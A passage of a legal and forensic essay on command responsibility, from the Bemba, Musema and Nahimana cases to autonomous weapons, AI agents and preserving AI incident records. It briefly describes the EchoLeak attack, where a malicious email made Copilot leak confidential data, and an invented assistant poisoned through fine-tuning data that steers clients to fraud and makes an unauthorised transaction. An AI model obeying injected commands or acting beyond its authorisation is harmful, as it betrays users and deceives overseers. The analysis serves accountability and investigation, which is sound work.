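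Judges have been fairly strict about inferring that a superior knew of crimes. Rank alone does not prove knowledge, and rumours or general press reports usually do not either. Bruno Stojić, a Bosnian Croat defence official, had received reports on military operations around Prozor, but these did not show that he knew of crimes there. The judges who tried Théoneste Bagosora, a Rwandan colonel, found it "difficult to accept" that he was not getting reports like those that UN observers were sending to their own mission. The appeal judges called this speculation. In other Rwandan cases, they distinguished between knowing that the country was in chaos and having information that one's own subordinates might commit crimes. They also criticised trial judges for writing that crimes were "highly unlikely" to have escaped a general's attention, since circumstantial evidence proves knowledge only if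 no other inference is reasonable.

### Necessary and reasonable measures

Necessary measures are those that show a genuine attempt to prevent or punish the crime, and reasonable measures are those within the superior's actual power. That power can be wider than the superior's formal authority. A superior with no legal right to punish can often still open an investigation or report the crime to someone who does have that right.

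A superior's duty to prevent a crime begins when the superior learns, or has reason to know, that it is coming. The duty to punish begins once there are grounds to suspect that the crime has happened. The duties are separate, and in Blaškić the appeal judges held that punishing the culprits afterwards does not make up for failing to prevent a crime the superior could have prevented. The more serious and imminent the crime, the faster the superior must act.

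Routine orders to obey the law may not be enough to clear a superior of responsibility. Military tribunals after the Second World War faulted commanders for failing to obtain reports on whether operations had been lawful, to discipline offenders, to protest against criminal acts or to insist that their own superiors intervene. Prosecutors can often prove these failures by pointing to the absence of a document that should exist, if they can show that the archive is reasonably complete.

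### Commanders and civilian superiors under Article 28

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the ICC, has separate rules for military commanders and other superiors. Under Article 28(a), military commanders and people who effectively act as commanders are responsible if they knew of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". Under Article 28(b), all other superiors, including civilians, must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. The crimes must also have concerned activities within their effective responsibility and control.

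In the ICC's main case on Article 28, that of Jean-Pierre Bemba, the pre-trial judges read "should have known" as a duty on commanders to actively find out what their troops are doing, whatever information is available. This is stricter than the ICTY's test. The judges thought the drafters had meant to be tougher on commanders than on other superiors. The appeal judges later asked the parties how the two tests differed, but the majority decided the case without answering the question.

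The three tests would probably treat the following superiors differently:

| What the superior did | "Had reason to know" (ICTY and ICTR) | "Should have known" (Article 28(a)) | "Consciously disregarded" (Article 28(b)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a report that clearly described the crimes and set it aside | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Never opened an alarming report | Responsible | Responsible | Probably not responsible, unless avoiding it was deliberate |
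| Never arranged to receive any reports | Not responsible | Responsible, on the pre-trial judges' reading | Not responsible |

Article 28(b) is the closer model for a company. An army has authority over its soldiers day and night, and can confine them to barracks and court-martial them. A manager can give instructions, withhold a bonus, dismiss someone or call the police, but usually has no say over what employees do at home. International Criminal Law Services notes that tribunals therefore interpret a civilian's power to punish more broadly. A civilian superior can have effective control if they have a duty to report crimes and their position makes it likely that the reports will lead to an investigation or disciplinary action.

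Applying the civilian rule to a company would mean checking its records for warnings that a superior received and ignored. If the finance director of the hospital that paid the forged invoice had received a clear warning about earlier forgeries and closed the ticket without acting, that would resemble conscious disregard. If nobody had set up an alert, the director would resemble the commander with no reporting system, who is liable only under the military rule. Article 28 bases that stricter rule on military command and does not extend it to everyone who has good information. Still, there is an argument for holding some technology companies to something like the military standard, because they can record everything their systems do and shut them down within minutes, which is more control than most commanders have.

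### A tea factory and a radio station

Alfred Musema ran the state-owned Gisovu Tea Factory in western Rwanda. During the 1994 genocide, factory employees took part in attacks on Tutsi refugees in the surrounding hills. In January 2000, the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda found that Musema was the employees' superior both in law and in fact. His authority was an ordinary employer's power to hire and fire. The judges did not find that he had the same control over other local people who joined the attacks, though he was powerful in the region.

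Musema's case shows that the head of a business can be a superior, but it is little help in judging a director who stays in the office. Northeastern University School of Law's *Musema (ICTR-96-13)* records that prosecutors charged him with transporting attackers, giving them orders and taking part himself. The judges found that he was present at the attack sites and had encouraged his employees' crimes by joining in. His presence left little doubt that he knew about the crimes.

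Ferdinand Nahimana is a better example of a superior at a distance. He was a historian and a founder of RTLM, a private Rwandan radio station whose presenters called for the killing of Tutsi. In 2007 the ICTR's appeal judges overturned his convictions for direct involvement but upheld his responsibility as a superior for the presenters' incitement to genocide. He had argued that he no longer controlled the station after the genocide began. Part of the evidence against him was that RTLM stopped broadcasting attacks on the commander of the UN peacekeepers in the summer of 1994 after Nahimana intervened. If he could get those broadcasts stopped, he could probably have stopped others. The judges also held that a superior can be responsible for subordinates' incitement without knowing exactly what they are saying.

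### The conviction and acquittal of Jean-Pierre Bemba

Bemba led the Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC), a political party with its own army in the north-west of the Democratic Republic of Congo. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president, Ange-Félix Patassé, put down a rebellion. They stayed until March 2003 and murdered, raped and robbed civilians. Bemba directed them mostly from Congo.

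He did respond to the allegations. In November 2002 he gave a speech telling the troops to stop mistreating civilians. He set up an inquiry, and a court-martial convicted seven soldiers. He also sent missions to look into reports of crimes, and wrote to the UN's representative in the country and to the president of FIDH, a human rights federation that had published a report on the crimes. Two witnesses said that crimes in the area fell after the speech, two said that nothing improved, and one said that things got worse.

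The trial lasted years, with 77 witnesses and 733 items of evidence. On 21 March 2016 three judges unanimously convicted Bemba under Article 28(a) of murder and rape as crimes against humanity, and of murder, rape and pillaging as war crimes. They later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. They found that he knew of the crimes and could have stopped them, because he controlled the MLC's money, had ultimate disciplinary authority and could order the troops home. They considered his measures inadequate and mainly meant to protect the MLC's image. The inquiry, for example, had not asked suspects about murder or followed up reports of rape. The judges said he should have, among other things, trained the troops properly, paid and fed them, given clear orders, moved them away from civilians and withdrawn them sooner.

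On 8 June 2018 the ICC's appeal judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) dropped some of the crimes because they were not properly within the charges. For the rest, the majority held that the trial judges had made serious errors in assessing the measures he took to prevent or punish the crimes. The majority did not decide whether he had effective control or knew of the crimes.

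The majority thought the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for a remote commander to investigate crimes in a foreign country, where the MLC depended partly on local authorities. The trial judges had found that Bemba made no effort to refer the matter to those authorities, but they had ignored his uncontested claim that he had written to the prime minister asking for an international inquiry. They had treated his wish to protect the MLC's reputation as a sign that his measures were not genuine, although a commander can do the right thing for selfish reasons. They had also faulted him for not redeploying his troops, which the prosecution had not included in the charges.

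The majority's general rules will probably outlast the case. A commander need not take every conceivable measure, and may choose the least disruptive one that can reasonably be expected to work. Judges must identify what this commander should have done at the time, not just compare the crimes with a list of things the commander might have done. Before blaming a commander for an independent body's poor inquiry, they must establish that the inquiry had serious defects that could be corrected, and that the commander knew of them and had the authority to correct them. A company that had commissioned a weak safety audit could argue that the same must be proved against it.

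The number of crimes also mattered, because measures that are inadequate for 500 crimes might be adequate for 20. According to International Justice Monitor (2018), 5,229 victims took part in the trial, but the trial judges found only 3 murders, 28 rapes and 21 acts of pillaging proved beyond reasonable doubt. The majority objected that the trial judges had assessed Bemba's response against a much larger number of crimes, which they had never quantified and had based largely on weak evidence such as media reports with anonymous sources.

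*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański* would have upheld Bemba's conviction. The two judges thought appeal judges should ask whether a reasonable trial court could have reached a finding, and that the majority had overturned findings because of doubts it formed after looking at a small fraction of the evidence. They pointed out that two of Bemba's missions had operated in the Central African Republic at the height of the fighting. The majority took the inquiry's mix of Congolese and local members as a sign of his difficulties, but the dissenters thought it showed that he could overcome them.

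*Concurring Separate Opinion of Judge Eboe-Osuji* replied that all five judges had reviewed the same evidence over about two years. Eboe-Osuji had at first favoured a retrial, but he voted to acquit because he saw no proof that Bemba had connived in the crimes or condoned them. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison, the other two judges in the majority, argued in *Separate opinion* (2018) that the main duty to control soldiers falls on their immediate commander. On this view, a senior commander must make sure that the commanders directly below are doing their job, and replace or support them if they are not.

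Critics focused on remoteness. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warned that general distinctions based on location could let distant commanders shirk their duties, and noted that the trial judges had in fact considered where Bemba was. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* defended using motive as evidence of whether measures were reasonable, but found serious problems in the trial judges' analysis. A contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* objected that Article 28 requires "all" necessary and reasonable measures and that the majority had set the bar "quite low".

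The majority seems to have been right about the letter and the redeployment, because an accused person must be able to answer the case against them. Its argument about distance is less convincing. Being abroad made it harder for Bemba to interview victims but did not stop him from paying his soldiers or ordering them home.

### Whether the superior's failure must have caused the crime

The ICTY did not require proof that the superior's failure caused the crime. But under Article 28 a superior is responsible for subordinates' crimes "as a result of" a failure to exercise control properly over them. *Command Responsibility* (Galand, Hunter and Utmelidze, 2016) treats this as a new causation requirement that earlier legal instruments did not contain.

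Bemba's trial judges agreed that his failure had to be connected to the crimes in some way, but they did not think it had to be a but-for cause, meaning one without which the crimes would not have happened. They never said what lesser connection would be enough, because they found that Bemba's failures met even the but-for test. For instance, MLC soldiers without enough pay or food had an informal rule, "Article 15", to do whatever was necessary to make ends meet. The dissenting appeal judges accepted that proper pay and rations would have reduced the risk of pillaging, and with it the risk of rape and murder.

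Two of the trial judges proposed their own tests. Judge Kuniko Ozaki would have asked whether the crimes were a reasonably foreseeable result of the failure. Steiner (2016), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sylvia Steiner*, would have required a high probability that proper control would have prevented the crimes, or at least changed how they happened. Monageng and Hofmański adopted Steiner's test on appeal. They thought a strict but-for test would be unworkable, since one can almost always imagine subordinates disobeying even the best commander. But they also thought a criminal court cannot convict people of crimes to which they have no connection.

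Van den Wyngaert and Morrison rejected any requirement to prove causation. Article 28 also covers superiors who fail to report a crime after it has happened, and a later omission cannot cause an earlier crime. The pre-trial judges had tried to solve this by saying that failing to punish one crime makes further crimes more likely. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison replied that prosecutors would have to prove this each time, by showing that the later perpetrators knew of the earlier crime and the commander's inaction, and that this knowledge influenced them. If no further crimes followed, a commander who covered up a massacre would escape responsibility. They added that the French and Chinese texts of Article 28 seem to attach "as a result of" to the superior's responsibility rather than to the crimes.

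They also argued that a superior who does nothing does not change the risk of crime, and so causes nothing. This is their weaker argument, because it would apply to almost any omission. Most people would say that a lifeguard who ignored a struggling swimmer helped to cause the drowning. The argument about cover-ups is much harder to answer, and the best response may be to require causation for failures to prevent crimes but not for failures to report them. But the wording of Article 28 does not clearly allow this, and the appeal judges left the question open.

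### Guilty of the crime, or of neglecting a duty

The disagreement about causation depends partly on what the superior is guilty of. In the ICTY's Krnojelac case, the appeal judges said that a superior is charged with failing in the duty to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, not with the crimes themselves. On that view, prosecutors need not show that the failure caused anything, just as a driver can be guilty of speeding without hitting anyone. But Article 28 makes the superior "criminally responsible for crimes" that the subordinates committed, and the trial judges convicted Bemba of murder and rape, although nobody alleged that he had killed or raped anyone himself.

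Treating the superior as guilty of the crime itself reflects how much harm a leader can allow. It also means that a superior who should have known about a rape, but did not, can be given the same label as the rapist. Eboe-Osuji tried to narrow the gap between the superior's fault and that label by requiring a wilful failure that comes close to sharing the intention to commit the crime. This would protect careless superiors from a label they do not deserve, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "should have known".

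Treating the offence as neglect of duty avoids the problem and lets a court set the sentence by how bad the neglect was. But if a leader knowingly let a massacre happen, a conviction for neglect may make the crime look like poor administration. *New court same division*, an article on the Bemba judgments, concludes that decades of case law and academic debate have not resolved these disagreements.

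## Whether an AI system can take the place of a subordinate

Some lawyers want to extend superior responsibility to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. If such a weapon hits civilians whom nobody meant to attack, a prosecutor may have no order or criminal intent to prove. Superior responsibility is attractive because it requires neither an order nor criminal intent from the leader.

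The argument has three premises: someone controls the system, can know what it tends to do, and can stop it. If all three are true and that person does nothing, they look very much like a commander who ignores what the troops are doing. But the conclusion also requires that a machine can be a subordinate and that what it does can be a crime, and most of the disagreement is about these two premises.

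### The argument from control, knowledge and the power to stop

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue in detail that an AI system can take the place of a subordinate. They discuss software that attacks computer networks, such as Stuxnet, the worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. A commander who launches such a weapon to kill civilians is guilty as a perpetrator. Responsibility is harder to assign when the weapon selects its own targets in a changing network and the commander neither intended nor foresaw the target.

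Buchan and Tsagourias argue that commanders have effective control over an autonomous cyber weapon because most of the signs of such control listed by the trial judges in Bemba apply to it. A commander can give the weapon instructions, confine it to certain networks or hours, watch it in real time, and replace or withdraw it. The weapon makes its own decisions, but so do soldiers within a system of command. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that control may be missing if the weapon acts too fast to supervise, pursues a goal outside its instructions, or is out of reach. Stuxnet's operators, for example, could not contact it after its release because the network at Natanz had no connection to the internet.

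To establish knowledge, the argument relies on the "should have known" test for military commanders. Commanders must learn the weapon's limits and question its reports, and not understanding the technology is no excuse. A warning might come from an exercise in which the weapon mistook a civilian network for a military one, or from a security company's report of a defect. If the weapon lists its targets before attacking, a court could infer that the commander actually knew, but not if the list is unintelligible or the attack follows within nanoseconds.

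The commander can also do a lot to prevent harm. Before deployment, the commander can test the weapon, limit where and for how long it runs, and give it a list of protected targets. Afterwards, the commander can have it recoded or switch it off. If it is loose on an enemy's closed network, the commander may have to warn the enemy. Nobody can punish a program, but Article 28 refers to "repressing" crimes, and Buchan and Tsagourias think patching or withdrawing the weapon would be enough to meet that requirement.

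They would impose the same duty on a commander who inherits a weapon that has already committed a wrong, although tribunals have refused to hold successors responsible for crimes committed before they took command. The argument for successor responsibility may be stronger for machines than for soldiers, because a defect remains until someone patches it, while a soldier who has committed one crime may never commit another.

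The three premises are often true of civilian AI agents too. The hospital whose agents paid a forged invoice could presumably have lowered their payment limit, read their logs and suspended them.

### Control over people and control over tools

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, accepts that people can control autonomous weapons but denies that this is the control a superior has, because effective control is control over individuals. Some of the signs of effective control in the Bemba list, such as the power to promote and discipline or a shared ideology, make sense only for people. Those that fit an autonomous weapon, such as the power to replace it or confine it to an area, also fit every other weapon, including a howitzer, which nobody calls a subordinate.

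More fundamentally, Spadaro argues that the law of war imposes duties on people. A commander can delegate authority to a soldier because the soldier is also bound by the law, so there is a responsible human at each level. Military training relies on soldiers' common sense and basic morality, backed by the threat of punishment. A weapon has no legal duties, even if people attribute agency to it. Spadaro cites a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator.

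Supporters of the extension can reply that commanders are responsible because they are well placed to prevent harm, whether soldiers or machines would cause it. This is a good reason to impose duties on whoever runs a dangerous system, but it is less convincing as an interpretation of Article 28, because the article refers to "forces" and "subordinates", and criminal courts should be reluctant to extend liability by analogy.

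Even if the analogy is rejected, commanders and others who plan an attack must take precautions in choosing their weapons, although Spadaro notes that breaching this duty is not in itself an international crime. Criminal liability may also arise more directly. The Asser Institute's *New publication failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023) describes Marta Bo's research on whether a person commits a war crime by failing to stop an autonomous weapon from carrying out an unlawful attack. On that approach, the failure is the person's own crime, so the weapon need not be treated as a subordinate.

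### Whether a machine can commit a crime or face punishment

A superior is responsible only for a subordinate's crime, and war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Buchan and Tsagourias answer the objection that a machine has neither partly by arguing that a weapon can meet the Rome Statute's definition of knowledge, which is awareness of a fact or of what will normally follow from an act. In their view, the weapon meets it because its sensors register the target and its code specifies that an attack will destroy it.

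They prefer the view that the subordinate must have committed a wrongful act but need not have had a guilty mind. If a soldier with a severe mental impairment kills civilians, the soldier may have an excuse, but a commander who could have prevented the killing is still responsible. They add that judges do not have to identify the perpetrators, and so cannot always examine what was in their minds. They also see the superior's offence as neglect of duty, which makes the subordinate's guilt less important.

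Spadaro replies that excuses are for exceptional cases, whereas a machine can never form a guilty intention. This seems right, since a thermostat also registers a circumstance and responds to it, and nobody would call that knowledge in the sense that matters for blame. The point about unidentified perpetrators does not help much either, because a court must still find that some subordinate was criminally responsible, as Orić's successful appeal shows. Treating the offence as neglect of duty best supports Buchan and Tsagourias's position, but Article 28 makes superiors responsible for the crimes themselves.

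Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* reviews other ways around the problem. Gabriel Hallevy suggests that patterns in a system's code could count as intent, for example if the system systematically targets protected people. Paola Gaeta would treat the weapon as an unwitting intermediary through which a human commits the crime. This avoids any question about the machine's mind, but the prosecutor must then prove that the human had enough control and foresaw the likely outcome.

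Spadaro also argues that nobody can have effective control over a machine, because effective control means being able to carry out a superior's duties, and nobody can discipline a machine or refer it for prosecution. This is the less convincing part of the case, because effective control is usually defined as the ability to prevent *or* punish, and someone who can switch a weapon off can prevent its next attack. Spadaro distinguishes machines from companies, which courts punish even though they have no minds, on the grounds that penalties such as the loss of a licence affect a company's human managers and stakeholders, while reprogramming a weapon can hardly deter anyone or serve as retribution.

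### Digital subordinates and digital co-perpetrators

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt existing doctrines without a new treaty. One of their main examples is Lavender, an Israeli military system that scored Palestinians in Gaza from 1 to 100 for their similarity to Hamas operatives. According to press reports they cite, it initially flagged as many as 37,000 men and had an error rate of up to 10 per cent. Analysts often spent twenty seconds checking each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Lavender only made recommendations, so a human formally made every decision.

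Scharf and Bazzy would treat such a system as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to make sure it was properly designed, tested and monitored, and any discipline would fall on the humans responsible for it. But if those humans are disciplined, they look more like the subordinates than the software does.

They would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders, because they shape what the system recommends. This is hard to reconcile with Delalić's acquittal in the Čelebići case, because influence is not effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias exclude manufacturers and developers for lack of effective control, except for a programmer who in effect shares command of an operation. To convict a procurement officer as a superior, a prosecutor should have to prove both that the officer bought the system and that they could have stopped it.

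Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and convicting the humans as accessories. They rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who supplied weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. In 2014, the ICC convicted him of contributing to the crimes of a group acting with a common purpose. They think similar reasoning could cover anyone who knowingly relies on a system that makes unlawful attacks more likely. The prosecutor would have to prove that the person contributed significantly to the crime and was aware of the risk.

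The comparison is weak because Katanga helped people who had a criminal purpose, whereas Lavender had no purpose of its own. If the humans using a system share a criminal purpose, a court can convict their helpers without calling the software a co-perpetrator. The judgment is also a poor basis for liability based on risk. Zamani reads it as refusing to extend liability to people who merely foresee a harm and accept the risk, and Buchan and Tsagourias cite it for the rule that the accused must be virtually certain of the consequence.

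Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which some lawyers have proposed, because it would allow convictions for grave crimes without any fault. They also think it would require a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute, which states are unlikely to accept.

### An offence of negligent deployment

Vuletic (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, proposes a new crime, the negligent deployment of autonomous weapon systems. It would apply to commanders, developers, manufacturers and contractors, including companies. The prosecutor would have to prove that the accused had a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and could have foreseen the danger given their own education and experience.

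The court would ask three things, each with its own evidence:

- **Knowledge:** what the accused knew or should have known about the system's limits, based on design documents, test data and records of similar failures.
- **Prevention:** whether they took reasonable precautions, such as human oversight, simulations and a plan for shutting the system down.
- **Response:** how they reacted to signs of trouble after deployment, based on monitoring records and any decision to intervene.

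In Vuletic's example, a commander deploys a drone despite knowing that it is unreliable at telling civilians from fighters in certain environments. The commander adds no human check and does not recall the drone when it starts behaving erratically. A commander who had taken all reasonable steps would have a defence.

This proposal fits accidents better than the others do, but Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. States would therefore have to amend the statute or agree on a separate treaty, and Vuletic expects some to resist. Vuletic also accepts that a manufacturer's negligence can be hard to connect to the harm, especially if the system has changed since its release, and that fear of prosecution could drive skilled people out of the field.

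Spadaro opposes bringing negligence into superior responsibility because doing so would widen the gap between what superiors did wrong and what courts convict them of. A separate offence of careless deployment largely avoids this objection, since superiors would be convicted of that offence and not of murder. National parliaments can also create such an offence without a treaty. Croatia introduced a criminal offence for harm caused by AI systems in 2025, according to Skaramuca's *Criminal Liability for Harm Caused by Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

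### A targeting system that errs unpredictably

Suppose an army uses an AI system to recommend buildings to bomb, and the system has passed thorough tests. It labels a shelter for displaced families as a weapons store. An officer approves the strike, which kills the families, and engineers cannot reproduce the error. The army keeps using the system without new restrictions. Two weeks later, the system labels a clinic as a command post, for reasons nobody can connect to the first error, and another strike follows.

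The proposals would probably lead to these results:

| Approach | What the prosecutor must prove | Strike on the shelter | Strike on the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing doctrine, as Spadaro reads it | A human subordinate committed a war crime; the superior knew or should have known and failed to act | No liability, because the officer thought the target was military | Doubtful, because the officer may still lack the required intent or knowledge |
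| Weapon as subordinate (Buchan and Tsagourias; Scharf and Bazzy) | The accused controlled the system, should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable measures | Probably no liability | Probably liable for keeping the system in use |
| Accessory to a digital co-perpetrator (Scharf and Bazzy) | The accused knowingly made a significant contribution to unlawful attacks | No liability | Liable only if awareness of a risk is enough |
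| Negligent deployment (Vuletic) | The accused breached a duty of care, and the harm was foreseeable | No liability if the precautions were reasonable | Probably liable for failing to respond |

Spadaro thinks that a first malfunction puts both the operator and the superior on notice, and that the superior might then have to take the system out of use until it is fixed. But a first error gives less warning of later ones that have nothing in common with it. *I Plead Ignorance* (2026) argues that modern AI is so unpredictable that users can remain ignorant of a weapon's risks even after an incident with civilian casualties. The army's commander could truthfully say that nothing about the shelter suggested a problem with clinics.

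After the first strike, however, the commander knew that the system could make a lethal error that nobody could explain. That was a good reason to suspend it, or at least to require independent confirmation of each target. But this knowledge did not make anyone virtually certain that the next building would be civilian, so responsibility even for the second strike is hard to establish under the approaches that require intent or knowledge.

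The number of errors an AI system makes may be predictable even when the individual errors are not. A commander who knew that the system had a 10 per cent error rate would expect about 100 mistakes in a list of 1,000 people, without knowing which names were wrong. It is unclear whether a criminal court would treat this as knowledge that a particular attack would hit a civilian. Knowing the error rate would be strong evidence of negligence if reviewers had only twenty seconds to check each name.

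Buchan and Tsagourias say that it may be unreasonable to expect a commander to foresee what a highly autonomous weapon will do, but that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon whose behaviour they could not reliably predict. On this view, the fault lies in the decision to deploy the weapon or keep using it, which the negligent deployment proposal addresses most directly. But a court would need a standard for what a reasonable commander does, and armies may not have written one. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that published Australian doctrine has not yet set a standard for commanders who act on AI-written strike recommendations and may have less than 90 seconds to decide.

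### Engineers and operators as subordinates

Treating an AI system as a subordinate is easily confused with treating its engineers and operators as subordinates of the executives or officers above them. The second needs no change in the doctrine, because the subordinates are human. If an engineer deliberately programs a weapon to attack civilians, and the director in charge finds out and does nothing, a prosecutor can use the ordinary rules on civilian superiors.

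But the prosecutor must then prove a crime by the engineer or operator. Spadaro points out that for a programmer, this means proving the required state of mind, a causal link between the programmer's work and the attack, and a connection to an armed conflict. For most war crimes, carelessness is not a sufficient state of mind. The law of war must also have applied at the relevant time, which could be a problem if the programmer finished the work in peacetime.

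If a weapon is so autonomous that its operator cannot form the required intent, the operator has committed no crime, and so the operator's superior is not responsible either. Greater autonomy can therefore protect both of them from responsibility. Spadaro's solution is to ensure that a human has enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible for what it does. The usual rules can then apply to that person's superiors.

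There may also be no single person whose conduct amounts to a crime. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that errors in the use of autonomous weapons are likely to result from a series of linked mistakes by humans and machines, and that accountability should cover the whole system. An investigator might find that one person chose a poor test, another designed a confusing screen and a third rushed an approval, and that none of them committed a crime.

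In the hospital case, the employee who told the agents to "clear the backlog" committed no crime, and the forger, who did, was not the hospital's subordinate. So the finance director could not be responsible as a superior on these facts, even if the doctrine covered fraud, which it does not. But if an engineer at the software firm had switched off a forgery check in return for a share of the money, an investigator could ask what the engineer's manager knew and did, much as in a war crimes case.

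### Control, knowledge and response as an order of inquiry

Civil courts and regulators can ask the doctrine's questions about control, knowledge and response without deciding whether software can be a subordinate. They can often find negligence or a breach of duty without proof that anyone committed a crime, so the objections about intent and punishment matter much less.

An investigator can start by listing who was able to change the system's permissions, cut off a customer or shut the system down, and on which dates. This shows whose knowledge is worth investigating, since a person who could do nothing about the danger is seldom at fault for failing to stop it. The investigator can then find out what warnings each of these people received and what they would have learned from reasonable checks. The investigator should judge each person's response from the date of the first warning, comparing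 it with what that person had the power to do at the time.

In the hospital case, suppose the hospital could lower the payment limit, the software firm could require human approval for large payments, and the model's developer could only suspend access. Suppose also that another customer had told the software firm that its agents accepted forged invoices, and the firm had not passed the warning on. The hospital had the most direct control over its money, but the firm would have more to justify.

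Developers sometimes have more control than their distance from the harm suggests. In *Code of War*, Bechrakis describes how Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk, and a federal judge blocked the label in March 2026. Bechrakis argues that international criminal law should apply its existing concepts of control, knowledge and foreseeability to the whole chain, including the companies that design the systems. A company that can enforce limits on how customers use its model has some control over that use. A company that states limits but doesn't enforce them may have very little, and Bechrakis warns that outsiders often cannot tell whether limits are enforced.

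When a system fails for the first time, there may have been no warning to respond to. The investigator should then also look at the precautions taken before deployment, as Vuletic's test does: what the tests covered, what limits the system had and whether a human checked its riskier actions. Even clear evidence of control, knowledge and a poor response does not establish liability by itself, because a claimant must still prove a duty of care and causation, and a regulator must identify the rule the company broke.

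## Securing the records before they are lost or altered

An investigator can establish who controlled an AI agent, what they knew and how they responded only if records from the time still exist. Some of these records last less than a second, and others are deleted after 30 days under a company's ordinary schedule. An investigator who arrives late may therefore find nothing, whereas late-arriving war crimes investigators sometimes still find papers in an abandoned office, as the Commission for International Justice and Accountability did in Idlib. Much depends on forensic readiness, which means making arrangements before any incident so that reliable evidence will exist after one.

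### Activity logs, system documentation and tool information

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the useful records into three categories. Different companies usually hold them:

| Category | What it includes | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, web pages and files the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, the results of safety filters, timestamps | Integrator or deployer; the developer too, if it hosts the model |
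| System documentation and access | Model version, change logs, training methods, settings; access to the model for re-running the incident | Developer for the model; integrator for the software around it |
| Tool information | Tools and their versions, permissions, how the agent got its passwords, errors, the tool's state before and after | Tool supplier; deployer or user for accounts and settings |

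The EchoLeak flaw, which researchers reported in 2025, shows why one category is seldom enough. A malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public advisories described what could happen, but Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Activity logs might show which it was. An investigator would also need documentation of the defences before and after Microsoft's patch to judge whether the patch fixed the cause.

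Tool information is easy to overlook because much of it is outside the agent's log. For example, screenshots of an agent's browser may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

Companies also delete records on purpose. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. A customer with such an agreement may hold the only record of what its agent did. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, extend that period if an investigation begins, and keep logs longer where agents make purchases or help with financial decisions.

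### What full, partial or outside-only access can establish

How much an investigator can conclude depends on which records they can get. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, an investigator has the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that training produced. With grey-box access, they have the logs, instructions, stored documents and tool calls of a system in use, but not the model inside it. With black-box access, they see only inputs, outputs and timing.

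In one invented example, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider, which has white-box access, links the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. The financial firm, which has grey-box access, can show that a suspicious entry in the assistant's document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. This supports a finding of medium confidence. A regulator with black-box access can use a substitute model to show that the harmful advice was systematic, but it cannot tell whether the fault was in the model or in what the model was given to read.

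Even with white-box access, investigators can rarely prove what caused a large model's behaviour, because methods for tracing it to particular training examples are approximate and hard for outsiders to reproduce. The company with the best access is also often one of the suspects. If a provider reports poisoned data in its own training set, the report is easier to believe because it goes against the provider's interests. If the provider blames the customer's documents instead, nobody else may be able to check the claim.

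Investigators can sometimes get more access by asking. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers let investigators examine a model on site or through a restricted connection when an incident is serious enough. But there is no standard procedure for this, so outside investigators usually depend on the developer's cooperation.

### The records that disappear first

Digital investigators normally collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of AI evidence by how quickly they disappear:

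1. The working memory of the chips running the model, which may be overwritten within a single request.
2. The context window, meaning the full text the model received.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit.
4. The ordinary memory of the servers running the agent.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The store of documents the agent can search.
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and its long-term memory.
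8. The model's weights.
9. Its training data and the history of how it was made.

Investigators can seldom recover the first item, so the context window is usually the most urgent record to save. They need more than the user's prompt, because the software around the model adds standing instructions and retrieved documents before sending it to the model. This combined text is usually lost when the request ends unless someone has saved it.

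Victims can have trouble obtaining the records at either end of this ranking. Those that disappear fastest exist only if someone had arranged to capture them, and the most durable ones, which often explain the most, usually stay with the developer.

However, a provider can update or retire a model without telling outsiders who don't hold a copy, and they may then test a different version from the one that caused the harm. This happens to the regulator in the invented example. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a behaviour to the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. The EU's AI Act does not yet define such a mechanism.

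### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

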